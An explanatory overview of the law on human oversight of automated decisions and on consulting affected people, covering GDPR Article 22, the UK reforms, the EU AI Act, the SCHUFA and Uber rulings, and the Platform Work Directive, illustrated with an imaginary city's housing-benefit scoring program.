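# Human oversight of automated decisions and consultation of the people affected

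## What human oversight and consultation are for

Governments, banks and employers use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or parole. Human oversight means that people monitor such a system and can understand, question, override or stop it. Laws in many countries now require it for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. Some laws also require an organisation to consult the people a system will affect, or their representatives, before using it, and to take account of their views.

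An imaginary city can illustrate both duties. The city pays housing benefit and has bought a program from a software company that scores every application from 0 to 100 for suspected error, such as undeclared income or a wrong household size. The program releases the payment if the score is below 70. Otherwise, it recommends refusal and sends the file to a caseworker, who reads it and decides. Before the launch, the city showed its plan to a council of claimants and asked for their view.

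The company is the provider and the city is the deployer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes both terms from the EU's AI Act. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. The claimants are the affected people. The overseer is the caseworker, whom the city assigns to review the program's outputs. If she pays a claim that the program recommended refusing, that is an override, and the override rate is the share of outputs that she and her colleagues change.

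The program makes an automated decision on low-scoring applications, because no one else looks at them. For flagged applications it provides decision support, which means it gives a recommendation to a person who formally decides. Neither term implies AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, includes both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data. The caseworker's review also misses errors in low-scoring applications. If a claimant forgot to list a child and the program scored her at 12, she gets too little money and no caseworker opens her file.

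Whether a program supports a decision or makes it depends on how staff use it as much as on its design. The EDPS argues that if a caseworker accepts a recommendation mainly because the program produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. It advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is deciding. Legal systems draw the line in different places. Canada's federal directive covers software that assists an officer's judgment as well as software that replaces it, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes a score that the officer sees while deciding. British data protection law has special rules for significant decisions that are solely automated. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* that these are decisions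 without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when a person considers the case and has the information, competence and authority to change the result. A British city would therefore come under those rules for its flagged files only if its caseworkers signed them without really reviewing them.

### Forms of human involvement

In the city as described, a caseworker must approve every refusal before it goes out. Baum and Laux compare a person in this position to a gate. If the city changed one setting so that the program refused a claim after two days unless a caseworker objected, she would become what they call a switch, someone who can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put approval and a time-limited veto on neighbouring steps of their well-known scale of automation levels, published in 2000. Baum and Laux object that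 the person's role changes in kind between them. If half the office were ill one day, an approval requirement would leave flagged claims piling up and people waiting for their money, whereas a time-limited veto would let refusals go out unread.

Baum and Laux go further and deny that approving every case is oversight. A person who must click "approve" for the process to continue is part of that process, and if she clicks without judgment she oversees nothing. They hold that an overseer stands outside the process, prepared to monitor it and able to step in. Most people use the word more loosely and would call the caseworker an overseer in both arrangements. But the stricter usage points to a real conflict, because someone who helps run a process every day is badly placed to judge it from a distance, even if no one else is available to oversee it.

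A caseworker who sees one file at a time can't see that the program flags applicants with foreign names twice as often as others. Somebody has to look at thousands of scores together to find that pattern. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and separate it from the real-time correction of single outputs. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. Whoever reviews aggregate performance can have the system recalibrated, redesigned or retrained, or can change how staff use it. These changes improve future decisions, but they don't help a claimant whom the city has already wrongly refused unless it also reopens old files.

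In an appeal, a person re-examines the decision about one claimant after it has taken effect, perhaps with payslips or a landlord's letter that the program never had. Appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to contest it.

### Purposes of oversight

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that legislators who require a human in the process rarely state what they want that human to do. They list nine possible roles, some of which have little to do with the quality of the decision. A human may be there to slow a system down, to preserve a job, or simply to show that something has been done about automation. They suspect that many humans in such systems mainly serve that last purpose. Four purposes matter most for decisions about benefits, work and liberty.

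The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from their tax refunds and wages when they did not answer. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made with no human involvement at any stage were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The agency may have given its staff a different mix of cases, so the gap is a poor measure of what review achieved, and 44 percent is still a very high error rate for a process that includes a person. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

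A rule that suits most people can produce the wrong decision in an unusual case, even when the facts are correct. An overseer who knows the circumstances can adjust the decision.

Protecting rights is a separate aim, because an accurate program can still wrong people. If claims from one district really do contain more errors, a program that picks up the pattern will refuse honest claimants there more often because of their address. Crootof and colleagues treat correcting such bias as a distinct task, since the output may be statistically accurate and still conflict with society's values. Some also argue from dignity that deciding about a person from her data alone treats her as an object. In the strong form of this argument, the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects such a stark view of automation as anachronistic. Crootof and colleagues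 find a weaker form more palatable. In this form, the human matters because of what she does, such as considering individual circumstances or letting the claimant contest the result, so a caseworker who signs without reading adds nothing.

A third reason is to keep someone answerable. If the caseworker has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, she can fairly be held responsible for it. But an organisation can just as easily blame someone who has none of these. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which shields the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. A caseworker who has ninety seconds for each file and whose name is on every refusal would fit this description.

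The last purpose is to let a person be heard. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case that didn't involve software, the UK Supreme Court considered prisoners who wanted to put their case to the board in person. The board rarely allowed this. In 2009–10 it sent only 145 of 12,388 recall cases to an oral hearing. Lower courts had asked mainly whether a hearing would lead to a better decision. Lord Reed accepted that it often would, but held that hearings also show respect for people whose rights are at stake, by letting them take part in the decision if they have something relevant to say. He cited an eighteenth-century dictum that God heard Adam before passing sentence on him, even though an omniscient judge had nothing to learn from the hearing.

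Reviewing a file and hearing a person are different acts, and either can happen without the other. If the city gave its caseworkers ample time, access to tax records and full authority to override the program, they might catch most of its mistakes without any claimant speaking to anyone. The city could also have a caseworker telephone every claimant before a refusal and listen carefully, but with no power to change the result. Crootof and colleagues argue that the powers a person needs depend on her role. She must be able to change the outcome if she is there to correct errors. Giving honest reasons for a decision requires insight into how the system reached it but not the power to alter it, and absorbing blame requires only her presence.

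There is some evidence that the people affected notice the difference. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an earlier study which found that the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. In partial contrast, a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, although the origin of the data mattered far more. Both studies measured perceptions, and a claimant may feel well treated by a process that gets her case wrong.

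### Purposes of consultation

Oversight usually begins once a system is running, but consultation is best done earlier, while the deployer can still change or abandon the plan. Consultation can supply knowledge that the deployer lacks. The claimants in the imaginary city may know that warehouse workers report their income late because their employers send payslips late, a delay the program treats as concealment. Consultation can also lend legitimacy, since people accept a burden more readily if someone asked them first, and it can share some power with them. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" when organisations design and deploy such systems, partly because it hopes this will make the overseers more motivated and accountable.

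A dispute over local taxes shows that a consultation can serve one of these purposes without serving another. In 2010 the British government announced that from April 2013 each council would have to make its own scheme for rebates on council tax, the local property tax, with about 10 percent less government funding. Each council had to consult people with an interest in the scheme before making it. In 2012 the London borough of Haringey delivered its proposal by hand to the 36,000 households that received the rebate and invited all residents to respond online. It got back 1,251 questionnaires, about one for every 29 of those households. The consultation had some success as a way to gather knowledge, since the council spared disabled people from the cut partly because of the replies.

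In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court found Haringey's consultation on council tax rebates unlawful. The council's letter and booklet had presented lower rebates as the unavoidable result of the government's funding cut. They left out the options of raising the tax, spending less on services, or drawing on reserves of £76.8 million. These options were realistic, since about a quarter of English councils absorbed the whole shortfall without reducing anyone's rebate. The consultation let claimants influence who bore the cut in rebates, but did not ask them whether rebates should be cut at all.

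The judges in *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* agreed on the result but gave different reasons. A Legal Action Group digest of the case reprints the central passages. Lord Wilson began from fairness and named three purposes of consultation: better decisions, avoiding a sense of injustice, and the democratic principle. Lord Reed thought fairness to individuals was the wrong way to think about a measure that affected every resident. He saw the purpose of this duty to consult as public participation in the decision, and thought ordinary people could not participate meaningfully without some idea of the realistic alternatives. The imaginary city would repeat Haringey's mistake if it asked its council of claimants whether the threshold should be 70 or 80 without mentioning that it could hire more caseworkers or drop the program.

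The power that affected people gain depends on the deployer's duty. A deployer with a duty to inform must tell people that the software will score their applications. One with a duty to consult must also ask for their views before the decision is final and take the answers into account, but it still makes the decision. Co-determination, which applies in the workplace, gives worker representatives a right to withhold consent, so the employer cannot proceed without their agreement or a binding ruling. If the city wanted software to grade its caseworkers, the caseworkers' representatives might have this right, while the claimants whose rent depends on the other program would have, at most, a right to give their opinion.

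What happens in practice when a rule requires a human to review a decision, or a deployer to consult the people affected? The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, a law-firm blog post, the ICO also found that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when often no one was meaningfully involved. In the imaginary city, an answer would start with how many minutes a caseworker has for each file and how often she correctly overrides the program. It would also have to cover whether the plan changed after the claimants gave their view.

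## What the law requires of human reviewers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions made by software alone and gives people a right to have a human step in. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems even if a person formally makes every decision. British data protection law follows a looser version of the GDPR's approach, and newer laws about work borrow from both the GDPR and the AI Act.

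If the imaginary city were in the EU, its housing-benefit program could fall under both the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. But it covers only AI systems, so it probably wouldn't apply to a program that just added up points under rules written by officials. The GDPR applies to both kinds of program.

### Restricting decisions that software takes alone

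Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities list the grant or denial of housing benefit as a legal effect. Article 22 would therefore cover a refusal that the city's program issued by itself, and also a payment that was too low because the program had no record of a child.

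The article makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Sensitive data, such as health records, may be used in such decisions only under narrower conditions. The city has no contract with its claimants and could hardly call their consent free, so it would need a law that permits automated benefit decisions.

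A human can therefore be involved before or after a decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), distinguishes these two roles. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part before the decision is made. For decisions that Article 22 does cover, one of the safeguards is that a person steps in afterwards at the claimant's request. The paper deals mainly with the earlier role, although AP considers most of its advice relevant to the later one too.

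The UK used to have the same rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so giving each claimant a risk score counts. The more a decision depends on that score, the harder it is for the city to claim that its caseworker's involvement is meaningful.

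The British reform also loosened the restriction on automated decisions. Article 22B keeps a near-ban on solely automated significant decisions that rest wholly or partly on sensitive data, or that use a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interests. Other significant decisions may now be solely automated without fitting one of the old exceptions. A British lender that wants software to refuse loans no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, but Article 22C requires it to tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. Housing benefit decisions are harder to automate because claim forms often ask about disability, and a score that used the answers would fall under the near-ban.

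Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations about what does and doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out a cursory sign-off, or to give deployers a safe harbour by declaring that some modest form of review is enough.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

All of these protections apply only when a decision is "solely" automated or, in Britain, when it has no meaningful human involvement. This gives deployers a reason to add a human reviewer whether or not the reviewer does anything useful.

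Suppose a large employer uses software to reject job applicants. If the software rejects them by itself, the employer needs a legal ground, and rejected applicants can usually ask for a human to reconsider. Proper reconsideration takes time and may uncover mistakes. But the employer could instead have a recruiter sign off on each rejection in ninety seconds, or forty an hour. If her signature counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies, and applicants lose their right under it to contest the decision.

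The applicant may then be worse off than if the employer had openly automated the decision. She could have insisted that a person look at an automated rejection, but now the employer can reply that a person already has. A benefit claimant is usually better placed because she can often appeal under benefits law, whether a person or a computer made the decision. People turned down by an employer or a lender often have no comparable appeal. The rest of data protection law still applies to them, including the right to see their data, but it doesn't entitle them to a fresh decision.

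The incentive to use a nominal reviewer depends on what the deployer avoids by doing so. A nominal reviewer can make an unlawful process appear lawful where the law forbids automation, but only avoids the need for safeguards where the law allows automation with them. The British reform therefore weakened the incentive for ordinary data and left it in place for sensitive data. This is an argument for the reform, but the reform also allows more decisions to go out with nobody involved until someone complains.

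There is also a reasonable case for having a threshold. Nearly every office decision involves software, so a law that gave people special rights whenever software was used would cover many decisions that a person had properly considered. But it is hard for an applicant to prove which side of the threshold a decision falls on, because the deployer writes the procedure, sets the caseload and keeps the records, while the applicant sees only a letter with somebody's name at the bottom.

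### Tests of meaningful involvement

European data protection authorities anticipated the problem in their guidelines on Article 22. As AP quotes them, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight of the decision must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These conditions are sensible, but for several years there was little case law on how strictly courts would apply them.

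#### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not give more detail, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

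The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe OQ nothing under the rules on automated decisions and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

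The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between two organisations. The Court also describes the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never invokes her right. However, the Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. Refusal in almost every low-scoring case is enough, but it is unclear whether following the score in four cases out of five would be.

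#### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious patterns and that staff in a specialist risk team investigated and decided. The lower court had accepted this in 2021, noting Uber's explanation that two members of the team had to agree on a deactivation.

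The appeal court concluded that the human part in Uber's deactivations of drivers was "not much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the deactivations as solely automated. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and it hadn't given the drivers a personal hearing before deactivating their accounts. The court also held that a driver's access to work and income is important enough for the decision to affect him significantly. In the Ola case, it reached the same view of automated deductions from drivers' pay. The rulings gave the drivers a right to information about how the companies had reached these decisions.

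The Uber ruling matters in practice because the court expected Uber to substantiate its claim of real review, and counted against the company what it failed to explain. A driver can't prove that someone only glanced at his file for a minute. The ruling also shows that a second reviewer doesn't make a review meaningful if neither reviewer can be shown to have done much.

#### The regulators' criteria

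Courts assess human review after the event, whereas AP set out to help organisations arrange it properly beforehand. It published its paper as a draft in March 2025, took comments until 6 April and planned a revised version for later that year. The draft draws on the European guidelines, academic research, court decisions and the experience of AP's own staff. AP stresses that the draft isn't a checklist, since what matters depends on the process and the individual case.

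According to AP, a decision could still count as solely automated if the reviewer sees only data that the program has already processed and may not consider anything else, because she may have too little freedom to meaningfully influence the decision. AP gives examples of what a person can add. A program may treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would quickly see that someone had misplaced a comma. An empty address field may look suspicious until someone realises that the person's address is protected. A warehouse program may flag a worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

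An overseer therefore often needs more information than the program had, and sometimes has to contact the person concerned. AP qualifies this advice. Extra questions can intrude on someone's privacy or cause distress, and data protection law requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. People also have biases that a program may lack, and they can struggle to weigh many factors at once.

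In another of the paper's examples, software gives an applicant's cover letter a 9 for leadership, but the recruiter who interviews her doubts her leadership skills. His impression is hard to put into words, while the score looks exact, so he may begin to distrust his own judgment. He has full authority to disagree with the score, but such self-doubt makes that authority hard to use. In a further example, a company that handles insurance claims tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favor too often. Each reviewer can formally approve any claim, but the instruction discourages her from approving many.

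The rest of the draft covers the conditions a reviewer works under: the screen she uses, how much data it shows and in what order, the effect of routine, the timing of her review, and her workload, authority and support. It also covers training and continued testing. AP warns that attention to all this can hide a larger problem, since a decision may be unethical in itself however carefully someone reviews it.

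In Britain, the ICO consulted in 2026 on draft guidance on the new articles. Its criteria for meaningful involvement are close to the European ones. The guidance can only interpret the statute, and regulations under Article 22D would take precedence over it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also reported in September 2026, so the adequacy of the safeguards is still under political debate.

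The SCHUFA test concerns how strongly the outcome depends on the score, while the Amsterdam court and the regulators look mainly at the reviewer and her working conditions. These two approaches can conflict. A skilled caseworker with half an hour for each file might agree with the program 98 times in 100 because the program is good. She would satisfy the regulators' criteria, yet someone who looked only at outcomes would say that the city draws strongly on the score. A careless caseworker who overrides the program at random one time in five would look independent in the statistics but fail every other test. A sound assessment therefore needs evidence about both the outcomes and the reviewer's work, and the deployer usually holds all of it.

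### Requiring oversight whoever decides

Much of this argument doesn't arise under the AI Act. Its oversight duty depends on the kind of system and its use, so adding a caseworker to the city's process wouldn't remove the duty. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign suitable people to oversee it.

#### The provider's duty

*Article 14* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build some of them into the product, where technically feasible, and may identify others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider might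 add a warning to the caseworker's screen and specify that the deployer should have a second caseworker sample refusals each week.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must make possible for its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

1. They can understand what the system does well and badly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The city's caseworkers would need to know, for instance, that the program handles irregular wages poorly.
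2. They can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Whether awareness protects anyone is a question for psychology, and the Act simply assumes that it helps.
3. They can interpret the output correctly. A caseworker who reads a score of 82 as an 82 percent chance of error may be badly mistaken if the number only ranks claims against one another.
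4. They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. They can intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The last two abilities, overriding a decision and stopping the program, differ in scale. An override corrects a single claim. If a caseworker notices that the program has flagged every claimant in one street, overriding the files one at a time would be slow, so somebody needs to be able to stop the program.

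The overseer must be able to do all five things, but Article 14 doesn't require her to do them in every case or require a person to approve each output. The city could let the program release low-scoring payments without review and still comply, provided that somebody monitored the system properly. But Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to those payments as solely automated decisions. It complements Article 14, which governs how people supervise the system, by covering individual decisions that no person has considered.

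#### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to someone on a list of banned fans, two staff members would each have to compare the images before anyone turned him away. It would not be enough for one to countersign the other's decision.

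EU or national law may waive the Act's two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the Act's most demanding form of review may be missing where a mistake would do the most harm. The Act has no two-person rule for benefits, credit or recruitment.

#### The deployer's duty

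Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker needs competence and training to recognise a wrong output, and authority to act on it. A provider can supply a stop button but can't give her permission to press it. Support might include time, access to records and a manager who backs her when she overrides the program.

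The provision sets no minimum time per file and no maximum caseload, and it doesn't require deployers to record how often overseers disagree with the system. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has identified. A city that gave its caseworkers ninety seconds per file would struggle to argue that this was the "necessary support", but a regulator would have to base its case on that general phrase.

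Article 26 also contains some firmer duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which makes the provider's oversight measures binding on them. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk within the meaning of the Act. The logs could help with the problem of proof because they may show how long a file stayed open before someone approved it. The article also contains duties to inform workers and other affected people.

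The AI Act offers the person affected by a decision less than Article 22 does. She can complain to a supervisory authority, and Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in many decisions that significantly harm her, but she has no general right to have a human decide her case again. Authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement and can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching their duties. The Act therefore removes the incentive to add a nominal reviewer to escape regulation, but a deployer may still appoint one as an easy way to appear compliant.

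### Newer rules for work

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and it goes further than either law. Its Articles 10 and 11 apply to decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a company can't avoid them by saying its software only supports decisions.

Under Article 10, platforms must have enough staff to oversee the effects of these decisions, and must evaluate those effects at least every two years. The overseers need competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing the job. The AI Act has no equivalent protection, which matters because a reviewer who fears for her position for disagreeing with the system has little real authority. If oversight reveals a high risk of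 discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and may have to modify the system or stop using it.

Article 10 also requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. It doesn't say how carefully the human must decide, so on its own it could lead to nominal review. Article 11 makes nominal review riskier, because the worker can demand an explanation and speak to a contact person who has the competence and authority to discuss the facts. The platform must give her written reasons for the most serious decisions no later than the day they take effect. She can also request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a substantiated answer. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible,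 pay compensation. If these rules had applied to Uber's deactivated drivers, the drivers wouldn't have needed to prove that the decision was solely automated before asking for reasons.

California has approached human review through employment law. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. To address nominal review, the bill would also have required employers that relied "primarily" on the system's output to have a human reviewer examine it together with other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness accounts. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 947, which also requires human review when employers use automated systems in discipline and dismissal.

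### The regimes compared

| Law | Trigger | What the reviewer must do | Remedy for the person affected | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Reconsider the decision on request, with power to change it | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and contest the decision; complaint, court action and compensation | 25 May 2018 |
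| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest; complaint, court action and compensation | 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system, whoever formally decides | Monitor the system, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it where needed; two people must confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Complaint to an authority and, in many cases, an explanation; no general right to a new decision | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
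| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | A decision that a platform's automated system takes or supports | Oversee and evaluate effects, personally decide on suspensions and terminations, and answer requests for review within two weeks | Explanation, written reasons, review, and correction or compensation | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 947 | An employer's use of an automated system in discipline or dismissal | Review the case, so that the software doesn't decide alone | Enforcement under state labour law | Signed 30 September 2026; the default start date for such laws is 1 January 2027 |

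The GDPR and its British counterpart give individuals the clearest route to a new decision, but only if their case meets the threshold. The AI Act has no such threshold and specifies in far more detail what an overseer should be able to do, but it leaves enforcement largely to authorities. The Platform Work Directive has a broad trigger and provides individual remedies, but it covers only a limited group of workers.

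### The position in December 2026

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the amending law for final adoption in June, and Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it has been in force since July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments did not change the five abilities in Article 14.

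Some deployers will have even longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities using such a system must comply by 2 August 2030. If the imaginary city bought its program this year and never changed the design significantly, its caseworkers might wait until 2030 for the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

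It is also unsettled which systems count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed field can escape that status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Examples include systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, or improve work a person has already finished. The exemption is unavailable in many cases, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A program that scores individual claimants or job applicants therefore can't avoid the duties merely because a person reads the score. For other listed systems, providers might argue that a human decision-maker always stands between their product and the outcome, in which case even a nominal reviewer could keep a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address how human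 involvement affects high-risk status.

Article 22 of the GDPR has also been under revision, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions, which would have been similar to the existing ones. The Commission also wanted to settle what "necessary" for a contract means. According to Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, the proposal would permit solely automated decisions for a contract "even if a human alternative exists". Regulators currently interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a bank that could easily have an employee decide has trouble showing that it needs to automate. The change would have given that bank less reason to appoint a nominal reviewer, since it could have automated openly and provided the safeguards.

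Governments resisted the broader change early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found in March that a draft compromise in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) is a later compromise, dated 21 May. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) now affirmed the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The recital also appears to keep part of the Commission's idea about contracts, that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated options should choose the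 least intrusive one.

The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also appears to restore the wording of Article 22 as a right. It keeps human intervention and the chance to contest as safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent. Earlier that month, the Council's presidency had defended its compromise against complaints that it simplified too little. Its note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists seventeen simplification measures, none of which concerns automated decisions. This omission suggests that the compromise did not significantly relax Article 22, since the presidency would have had good reason to mention such a change.

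The member states agreed on their mandate on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Accounts by Cornelißen and by White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describe changes to AI training, cookies and data breach reporting, but neither mentions Article 22. Together with the June draft, this omission suggests that the Council has rejected the change from a right to a permission. It is less clear whether the Council has rejected the narrower point on contracts, which could survive in a recital and still influence how courts read the word "necessary".

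The mandate is only a negotiating position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Cornelißen, citing Rudl (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then agree on a text. Until they do, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018, and the SCHUFA ruling remains the leading authority on its scope. The deadline for the Platform Work Directive passed on 2 December 2026, but a directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, so what a courier can demand from her platform depends on whether her country has passed its law.

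## What the law requires by way of consultation

Most legal duties to consult affected people are weaker than the duties to review decisions about them. Employees with an elected works council have the best legal position, while benefit claimants and job applicants have a much weaker one.

### Duties to inform

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace. If a city bought AI software to grade its caseworkers, a short letter before the launch might be enough, unless national rules on informing workers required more. Article 26(7) doesn't require the city to explain how the grading works, wait for comments or answer them.

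Article 26(11) covers claimants and job applicants. It requires deployers to tell people when a listed system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The workplace rule requires notice beforehand, but Article 26(11) does not say when deployers must give notice.

The amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have required employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using such a system. An employer that negotiated seriously but failed to reach an agreement could still have gone ahead. The final Act kept only the duty to inform.

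The amendments of July 2026 also left that duty in place. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows changes to Articles 25 and 27 but none to Article 26. The duty takes effect in December 2027 for listed uses, together with the duties on oversight.

### Asking people during an impact assessment

An impact assessment is an obvious time to consult the people affected, because the deployer has to write down whom the system could harm. EU law requires two kinds of impact assessment, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights.

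Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Such uses expressly include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The city's program would qualify even though a caseworker signs every refusal, since the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. The city must describe what it plans to do with the data and why, assess the risks and whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, and set out how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the city must consult the data protection authority before starting.

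Article 35(9) also requires the deployer to seek the views of the affected people or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. The deployer initially decides for itself whether consultation is appropriate. The European data protection authorities limited this discretion slightly in guidelines issued in 2017. Under these guidelines, a deployer should record its reasons for not consulting or for going against the views it received. They allow it to consult through a survey or a question to staff representatives, and to decline to consult if doing so would compromise the confidentiality of business plans or require disproportionate effort.

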